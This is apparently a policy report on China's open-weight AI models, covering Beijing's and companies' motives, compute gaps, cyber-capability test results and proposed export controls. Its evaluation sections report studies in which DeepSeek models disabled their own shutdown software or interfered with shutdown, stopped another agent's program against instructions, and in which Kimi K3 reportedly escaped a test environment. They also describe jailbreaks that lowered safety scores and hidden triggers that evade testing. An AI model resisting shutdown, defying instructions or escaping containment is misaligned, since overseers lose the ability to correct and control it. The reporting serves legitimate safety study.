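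This relief would help in a lawsuit, but it might not reduce what open developers have to do now. Under the 2023 Measures, someone who only uploads weights already has none of a provider's duties. The relief would become useful once a new AI law created duties or liabilities for developers, and a company would then need the compliance system to qualify for it. Even a law that was lenient towards open source could therefore be the first to give publishers of weights a strong reason to document their safety work.

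The scholars favour some limits on open models. Several, including Zhou and Zhang Linghan, support tiered governance, with stricter rules for more capable or sensitive systems. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed one version at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file it with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not be allowed to open technology central to national security. The court did not adopt Chen's proposal.

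Huang Li, whose research had support from a major state fund, would go further and ban publishing the weights of any model on a prohibited list. The list would include models that could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, and models whose published parameters could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. The second test would be hard to apply, because models that write good code can usually find flaws in it too. Depending on how strictly the test is read, it could forbid the release of most of the models in the first table or none of them.

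## What do Beijing and Chinese companies gain from open release?

Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a calculated strategy that offsets a shortage of computing power, helps Chinese chipmakers, protects the state's independence and spreads Chinese influence. Companies also have commercial reasons for open release. Chinese officials have named only some of these gains in public, and scholars, founders and foreign analysts have inferred the rest. Some of the benefits to the state may therefore have had little to do with its decision to allow open release.

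| Gain | Do official texts name it? | Who else describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Users supply their own computing power | Hardly; the 2017 AI plan speaks only of pooling equipment and talent | Foreign analysts |
| Chinese chipmakers can adapt to popular models | Leaders call for home-grown chips without tying them to open weights | Foreign analysts, DeepSeek's founder |
| No supplier can cut off the state's models | Partly; the first AI Safety Governance Framework recommended open source under supply-chain security | Chinese scholars |
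| AI spreads cheaply through the economy | Yes; the AI+ plan promotes both adoption and open source | Foreign analysts |
| Influence in developing countries | Yes, as help and cooperation | Chinese scholars and foreign analysts, as a way to spread Chinese standards |
| Fame, customers and staff | Rarely | The companies |

### Computing power

A company that publishes the weights of a popular model needs fewer chips to serve users than if the model were closed, because others can do much of that work on their own hardware. This helps Chinese developers more than American ones, since US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. Cheung and Wang see a second benefit in the improvements that developers around the world make to the models, which let China make up in software for some of what it lacks in hardware.

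American technology companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones on either of two estimates. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. It also cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $98 billion for China, which would cut the ratio from about nine to one to less than four to one. The providers it lists for the lower figure do not include ByteDance, which may explain part of the difference. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the four American companies to spend more than $400 billion in 2026 and Chinese spending to stay flat, but the four have since announced plans to spend well above that.

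Individual companies and models show the same gap. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4, the American model of 2025 with the most training compute, took about 33 times as many calculations to train as its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

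The widely repeated estimate that China has only 5 percent of America's compute is much less reliable. Cheung and Wang base it on minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which leaked online in July 2026. But Zhang's article for the financial outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports a narrower claim, that DeepSeek believed it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies. That describes one startup, and larger Chinese companies have more chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified them when it published a report carried by Fortune (2026). According to the same report, Liang suspended a new fundraising round partly because he was frustrated by what was appearing online, which suggests that at least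 some of it was genuine.

Open release makes it easier to serve a model, because other companies can run it on their own chips. Seven companies were selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and Moonshot did not need chips for their customers. Open release helps much less with training. A foreign developer who fine-tunes Qwen does not give Alibaba any hardware to train the next version. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

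Developers mostly gain knowledge from outsiders. Luong describes a loop in which laboratories build on each other's work. DeepSeek, for example, trained a Qwen model to reason like R1 and says the result can beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. ByteDance could therefore benefit from Alibaba's openness while keeping its own best models closed. Alibaba may dislike this, but from Beijing's point of view the benefit stays in China. Foreign developers benefit too. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, an interview with a Z.ai executive, the American researcher Nathan Lambert mentions that he trains models on the outputs of several Chinese ones.

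### Domestic chips

Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using a set of tools called CUDA, so a rival chipmaker has to persuade customers that popular models will also run well on its hardware. If a model's weights and design are public, the chipmaker's engineers can study it and tune their software to it without the developer's permission. Cheung and Wang argue that this makes Chinese models less dependent on American hardware, and that Washington can do little about it because its controls cover chips.

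DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the best-known example. According to Zhang's article, the minutes describe DeepSeek adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips using its own programming language, losing only 1 to 2 percent in performance. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, apparently told investors that the company needed the chips less than its bigger competitors because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that it was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. If the minutes are accurate, Liang shares the state's goal of self-reliance and is spending money on it.

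But DeepSeek and Huawei work together directly, and they could have done the same with a closed model under a confidentiality agreement. Publication matters more to smaller chipmakers that have no such partner, and it lets several of them work on one model at once. It doesn't help Huawei make enough chips, which is the main obstacle in the minutes. Cheung and Wang cite Liang as saying that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

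Foreign users might also become customers for Chinese hardware. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, a commentary in The Straits Times, argues that the spread of Chinese models promises new markets for China's chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure. China's semiconductor exports were 122 percent higher by value in June 2026 than a year before, but Tan links that rise to the worldwide boom in AI investment, so it is weak evidence that open models increase hardware sales. Foreign users can also run Chinese models on other hardware. A company in Brazil, for example, can run Qwen on Nvidia chips without buying anything from Huawei.

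### Models that no supplier can cut off

The sovereignty argument comes mainly from Chinese legal scholars. Zhang Huibin (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Xu Lei make it in a June 2026 journal article, which Cheung and Wang summarize. An organization that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the developer could still cut off the service. Only an organization that holds the weights can run the model offline for as long as it likes, and test and fine-tune it on classified data. At the court roundtable where Chen Bing proposed tiered rules, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

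The fear of losing access is reasonable. According to Tan, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026. It later eased the rule for Fable, but only selected American organizations could use Mythos.

There is also demand in China for models that customers can run on their own machines. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, told ChinaTalk that some Chinese companies will not send their data to any outside provider, "not even to Z.ai or even Alibaba." By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. In ChinaTalk's view, much of this adoption was a fad, although some of the business customers stayed.

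Sovereignty gives the state a good reason to want copies of the best models, but a weaker reason to let foreigners have them too, because holding the weights does not require publishing them. The army or a state bank could license a closed model, receive the files under contract and run them offline, and Beijing has enough power over Chinese developers to insist on it.

Publication more clearly helps the many organizations that could not negotiate such a contract. A county government or regional hospital can download DeepSeek's files and pay a local firm to install them. Li says other companies already do this work without DeepSeek's involvement. This fits the aim of the AI+ plan.

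Luong thinks cheap adoption could eventually give China an advantage that export controls cannot affect. A factory that adapts an open model for quality inspection collects production data, the data improve the model, and the better model handles more work. In one Guangdong factory, AI trained on camera footage cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Chinese companies could repeat this across a very large manufacturing base.

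However, the improved data may never get back to the model's developer, since factories have good reason not to share it. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie complained in People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". By Luong's own account, most of this work also needs only small, specialized models, which use much less computing power. Beijing could get nearly all the benefit if companies published small models and kept their flagships closed, as Alibaba has done at times.

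### Influence in developing countries

Officials speak most openly about this gain, though they present it as generosity. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries.

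A day later, the National Development and Reform Commission published an action plan with eight initiatives, including one on sharing open-source ecosystems and another on jointly developing rules and standards. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists all eight. According to Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026), the plan never names WAICO but is "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

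Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. In their view, access to models does for WAICO what loans did for the bank. The comparison is helpful but limited, because WAICO cannot withhold a file that anyone can download the way a bank can refuse a loan. A country therefore does not have to join to use Qwen. Membership gives Beijing more leverage when it offers things in short supply, such as training places, computing power and technical help.

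Many people use Chinese models. The table combines earlier figures with some of the most recent ones, which come from Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

| Measure | Chinese models | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% for American developers | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% | – | Meinhardt and colleagues |
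| Usage on OpenRouter, late 2025 | Nearly 30% | 1.2% in late 2024 | Takshashila Institution |
| Adapted models built on Qwen, end of 2025 | Over 100,000 | More than any Western family of models | Luong |
| Adapted models built on Qwen, August 2026 | Over 200,000 | – | Takshashila Institution |
| Total downloads of Qwen, August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Ahead of Meta's Llama | Takshashila Institution |

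These numbers show rapid growth but not how much people rely on the models. A download may lead to years of use or to none, and OpenRouter is a single marketplace that does not count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own computers. Meinhardt and colleagues stress that nobody knows the full extent of use, because people can use open models anywhere. Luong also repeats one investor's rough estimate that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models, which is best treated as a guess.

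The table also does not separate developing countries from rich ones. Cheung and Wang say uptake in Africa and Latin America has been quick, but many of the best-documented adopters are wealthy. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, and Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers.

Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that if China offers powerful open models as a "digital public good", other countries will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more persuasive and longer-lasting than exporting rules alone. The official action plan is more modest. A summary from Fudan University describes the plan's initiative on standards as a way to align different countries' systems and make them more inclusive.

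China's own experience suggests that Zhang and Xu are half right. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama and copied its design. These laboratories adopted American technical choices but not American ideas about how to govern AI. A foreign developer can likewise take Qwen, retrain it to answer political questions differently and offer it under local law, because the permissive licences that made Chinese models popular impose almost no conditions.

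Rules are more likely to spread through services than through downloadable models. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A government that buys the whole service depends on Huawei for hardware, maintenance and perhaps security practices, and would find it much harder to switch to another supplier than one that had only downloaded the model.

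### What companies earn

Z.ai has explained its choice of open release more fully than most. Its flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li says that after DeepSeek released R1, Z.ai realized that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money from an API and other business. He compared this to making the cake bigger before taking a bite.

Another reason for open release was that many American companies will not trust a Chinese company's API with their data, but may run a Chinese model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. Under the licence of a model like GLM-5.2, that host does not have to pay Z.ai, so Z.ai mainly gains reputation from these users. Reputation abroad also helps sales at home. Li says Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans write about models, and that Chinese business customers consider a supplier's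 international standing.

Openness may also help with hiring, although the evidence is thinner. Li admits that startups like Z.ai pay less than ByteDance and Alibaba and need ambitious people who enjoy the work. Doctoral students at Z.ai can count their work on its models as a research achievement, which is easier when other scientists can examine the result. Luong thinks popular open models help new companies attract staff and capital, and cites MiniMax, whose share price doubled on its first day of trading in January 2026. But MiniMax also had popular video generators, so the rise does not show how much openness contributed.

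Open release makes it harder to charge for a model, because customers can get it for free. Li says they often ask Z.ai why they should pay for its service when they could run the model themselves. To persuade them to pay, the company offers faster responses, extra tools and a subscription for programmers.

DeepSeek has the same problem, since it earns nothing when a bank installs its model in the bank's own data centre. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that charging R1's API price for all use could in theory bring in $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545 percent. Its actual revenue was much lower, partly because its website and app were free. According to an unofficial translation of the July transcript published by The Low Down, Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and said that, at worst, API sales alone could support a listed company. He did not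 expect any model developer to make windfall profits. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

Chinese companies may earn only modest profits from open models. Luong notes that in January 2026, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on one general index. Low prices attract users, but any company with enough chips can host an open model and undercut its developer.

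Large cloud companies have more to lose from open release. Li believes ByteDance dominates China's API market, and it does so with closed models. ByteDance already has customers, computing power and a famous name, so publishing Doubao would mostly help its competitors. Alibaba's incentives are mixed. Its open models can bring business to its cloud, whose customers include HP and AstraZeneca, but if it publishes its best model, rival clouds can sell that too. This is probably why it has changed its mind about open release so often.

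Open release is therefore most useful to a challenger that needs attention and lacks the chips to serve everyone. Tang Jie defended it on principle in a memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, arguing that real safety comes from broad participation and oversight. He wrote the memo shortly after Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on the best models. He may well believe his argument, but Z.ai's business also depends on open release. Liang expects only three or four Chinese developers to remain in serious competition. The survivors would have less need to become famous and more customers to protect. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement before selling access to K3, which may be an early sign of this change in incentives.

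## How dangerous are the released models, according to tests?

The clearest warnings from tests concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newest open-weight model attacks simulated company networks about as well as an American model that Anthropic tightly controls. There is less evidence on biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, and it is harder to interpret.

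### How good is Kimi K3 at hacking?

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's hosted service. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so Chinese officials could have read it in time to act.

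One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Testers record how many stages it completes, and at the last stage the attacker can run any code on the target. The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines for practising attacks. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.

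| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The 76.2 percent figure is an average for unnamed American models, reported in Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 was far behind these models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

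K3 completed the attack on the network only once, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A criminal could also try repeatedly. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. However, real victims may notice a failed attempt, whereas the test range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The range's designers also made sure that the attack could be completed.

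K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 is therefore less far behind in what a criminal could get from the public versions than the scores in the table suggest.

### Are open models catching up?

Older results show how quickly Chinese models have improved. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, CAISI gave DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 a score of 16.7. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out later that year, each scored 40, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 73.5. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5, so on this test an American company had given away more hacking ability than either Chinese one. (Kimi K2 Thinking did beat gpt-oss on another hacking test, by 50.5 to 42.2.)

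Companies' own figures can exaggerate progress. DeepSeek said in its technical report that its V4 model matched leading American models on many tests. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests in advance, found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including one on hacking.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, the easiest of which might suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security and the hardest a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step network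 attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was further back. Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI cautioned that it could not tell from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

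Within months, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, according to AISI test results reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a new range that simulates a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed AISI's most difficult range, although two newer OpenAI models have. Ten attempts are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking, but they are good evidence that the two models have similar ability.

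Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and K3.1 Pro's weights from November, so the gap was about five months. AISI says the gap has stayed broadly the same. This is not very reassuring, because closed models keep improving and open ones reach the same level a few months later. By November anyone with enough computing power, including the foreign nationals whom Washington had barred from Mythos, could run a model with similar hacking skills. Moonshot had deliberately reduced those skills before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

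### What have Chinese evaluators found?

British and American government testers have concentrated on hacking, and AISI warns against using its July results to draw conclusions about other dangers. Chinese organizations have tested a wider range of risks.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that no model it tested had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed study. Some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. The laboratory's rules call for controlled deployment of yellow-zone models, which is impossible once the files are public, so even a yellow result is a reason to reconsider open release.

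Concordia AI, which wrote the risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory, runs a platform that compares models over time on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduced the platform, which began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's latest results showed safeguards against misuse improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It also reports that another Chinese organization, a state-affiliated think tank, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

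In November, Concordia published a closer study of one model, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. Concordia compared the model with an earlier version from April, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best open and the best closed models in all five areas it tested:

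| Area | Result for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Can help a user find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may make certain laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses easier |
| Chemistry | Knows a good deal, but is not the strongest model tested |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it declines harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than other models |
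| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act secretly for long periods |

The biology result deserves the most attention, because Concordia named biology and cyberattack as the main misuse concerns. But a model that scores well on written biology questions can still be little help to someone without materials, equipment and practice.

To assess the risk of loss of control, Concordia also looked at how the model behaved, since an AI that can do little harm today may still show habits that would be dangerous in a stronger one. DeepSeek V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia advises caution about these results because the model often recognized that it was being tested. It might interfere more or less often if it believed the situation was real.

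Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, found something similar in a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model was safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several of them, including blackmail scenarios. However, when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when it had explicit instructions to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

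The fall from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its work rather than to survive, which is also how Fangcun explained the behaviour. That makes the problem easier to fix. A company that hosts a model can add the instruction to every conversation, but with downloaded weights, each operator has to know about the problem and add the instruction separately. The second test shows that even a clear instruction doesn't always work.

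There are similar reports about models other than DeepSeek's. An American security firm said in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, as some American models had done (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026).

### Why must testers examine the hosted model and its weights separately?

A test of a hosted chatbot measures the model and its guardrails together. If the guardrails block a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the service is safer but not whether the model could answer without them. A good result for the service can therefore be badly misleading about the downloaded model.

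In Concordia AI's study, testers attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, adapting them during the tests. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Adding guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI found that the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

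The difference will vary by model. Kimi K3's hosted version already attempted the hacking tasks that British and American testers gave it, so downloading the model would remove little protection. Who runs the model matters much more when DeepSeek V4 Pro is asked biological questions.

Even Concordia's tests without guardrails do not fully show how dangerous a downloaded model could be. Concordia used the model through an API and had no access to its inner workings. That is enough to test a model as its developer released it, but users will also fine-tune it. A proper test before open release would therefore include versions that the testers had altered to remove refusals or add dangerous knowledge. The testers would need the developer's help, because outsiders cannot fine-tune a model freely until they have the weights. China's launch tests for chatbots do not require testing altered versions.

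Open release makes later testing easier. Published files stay the same, so several laboratories can test the same version and check each other's work. A developer can change a hosted model at any time, and earlier test results may then no longer apply. AISI planned to retest Kimi K3 once it could download the weights, but the weights would already be public by then, so the results could only help people prepare.

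Tests of either version could miss some problems. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The report is political and also calls for an American alternative to Chinese models, but its general point is sound. If a model behaves badly only after a rare trigger, testers who never use that trigger will probably miss the behaviour.

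### What does a test score leave out?

The danger depends partly on the user's skill. AISI's testers are specialists, and their simulated attacks start with the attacker inside the network. A beginner with the same model might not get that far. An expert might get further than the tests did, because AISI did not try to improve the open models' performance and thinks its July results slightly underestimate them. DeepSeek V4 Pro cannot complete an attack by itself, but it could save a skilled hacker a lot of time.

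The best way to measure how much a model helps people would be to give two groups the same harmless task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. None of the biology results above comes from such a trial, so they are better evidence of what the models know than of what a person could do with that knowledge.

Few people own machines that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro well, but others can buy access cheaply from a hosting company. According to Martin, each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. In July, AISI estimated that a long attempt on its network range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it also tested. Hosting companies can monitor their customers and close their accounts, so the cost of hardware matters most to people who want to use a very large model in secret. That cost is a much smaller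 obstacle to a government or a rich criminal group than to an individual.

Benchmarks can't show how many people want to do harm, or whether they would choose a released model over the tools they already have. Both probably differ between hacking and biology. Many criminals already make money from breaking into computers, so they are likely to adopt a cheaper and more capable tool quickly. Very few people want to start an epidemic, but one success could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. It is therefore risky to treat a lack of known misuse as proof that a biologically capable model is safe.

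## Do the export controls proposed in October 2026 restrict open release?

Until October 2026, no Chinese rule clearly covered the publication of a model's weights. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed one, which would add 23 AI technologies, including the largest models, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. A company would then need a licence before it published such a model, but the commerce ministry says it will grant licences for open release automatically. The October draft would therefore stop few releases, if any, but it would give officials a much clearer legal means of stopping one if they changed their minds.

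### How did the proposal come about?

Anthropic's Mythos is an obvious candidate for what alarmed Beijing. Chinese discussion of limits on powerful models became much more concrete in the spring and summer of 2026, as British tests revealed the model's hacking ability and Washington restricted access to it. The October draft also covers AI that writes malicious code and AI that finds security flaws, both close to the skills that made Mythos worrying.

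This is only an inference from the timing and the subject matter. In the official Q&A accompanying the draft, the commerce ministry's spokesperson did not mention Mythos or any other foreign model, but said that all the major economies already control exports of this kind to some degree and that China had looked to international practice. Those remarks could refer to the American limits on Mythos, or equally to the chip controls Washington has imposed since 2022. Chinese officials also had a more immediate reason to act, because in April they had blocked the sale of a Chinese-built AI product, Manus, to Meta.

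Legal scholars supplied the idea of tiers. Chen Bing presented three at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, and would have allowed limited, strictly controlled release even in the most sensitive one. Gu Lingyun defended open weights at the same meeting but worried that nobody could recall them after release. Huang Li went further than Chen, proposing a "negative list" of models that companies could not publish. Neither proposal had official force. But Cheung and Wang noted that by late July Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, was explaining the logic of tiers to the public, which suggests that the idea had gained some support outside the universities.

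Most of what is known about officials' actions in the meantime comes from the press. Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang's summary of that report, officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks to June and says they involved the state planning agency and concerned foreign access to both open and closed models. Two weeks after the Reuters story, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting semiconductor companies and that its proposals extended to training data and chip designs (summarized in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training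 Data and Chip Technology*, 2026).

In October the ministry partly confirmed these stories. Its spokesperson said the two ministries had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the proposals, and had listened to the main companies before publishing them. The spokesperson did not name the companies or say what they had asked for.

The draft covers chip designs and models that companies trained on sensitive data, as the press had reported. But it does not limit foreigners' use of closed Chinese models over the internet, and the announcement does not mention the National Security Law. Officials may have dropped these ideas after hearing from the companies, as regulators did with the strictest parts of the 2023 chatbot rules, or the reporters may have heard about options that were never likely to be adopted.

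The companies had at least one argument against limits on open release. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for hostile governments but much weaker for criminals, who can cheaply rent access to a large open model.

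### What is on the list?

Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The proposal, in the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement 48 (2026), covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

Only a temporary duty to register exports took effect in October, but some coverage made the draft sound like a finished law. *Fortune* published Chan's (2026) *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, and the Guangzhou magazine *Nanfengchuang* ran an analysis by Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026) whose headline, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, called the draft an "AI ban".

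The table shows the main AI entries, drawn from the spokesperson's examples and three accounts of the annex, where the ministry set out the technical details. The accounts are Rong's article; Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), from a website that explains AI policy; and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| Category | Technology | Main conditions |
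|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
| Prohibited | AI agents | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and highly capable |
| Prohibited | Malicious code | AI that generates such code and varies it |
| Restricted | Large models | Trained on "important data" and then offered as a service, or above a threshold of size, computing or ability |
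| Restricted | AI agents | For example, able to coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 tools |
| Restricted | Security flaws | AI that helps people find them |
| Restricted | AI chips | Designs for chips made at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Restricted | Computing clusters | Technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Restricted | Information processing | Includes recognizing people by their voices |

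China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" are a wider and less sensitive legal class. A developer that keeps both kinds out of its training set avoids these two entries, so they should have little effect on a general model meant for open release. They could matter a great deal to a company that builds a model for a ministry or a power grid and then wants to sell it abroad.

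The agent entry could cover some open releases that the model entry does not. According to Rong, one of its tests covers software that can split a job into at least 20 linked steps, dividing the work with 80 percent accuracy and completing the parts with a 90 percent success rate. Rong thinks agent products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might qualify. A company that publishes a fairly small model with the software that turns it into an agent might therefore need a licence for the software but not for the model.

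### Which large models would need a licence?

For general-purpose models, the restricted entry has three tests:

- the developer used at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Rong and Token Runner both went through the annex entry by entry and agree that a model is restricted if it meets any one of the three tests. This makes the entry much broader than if a model had to meet all three.

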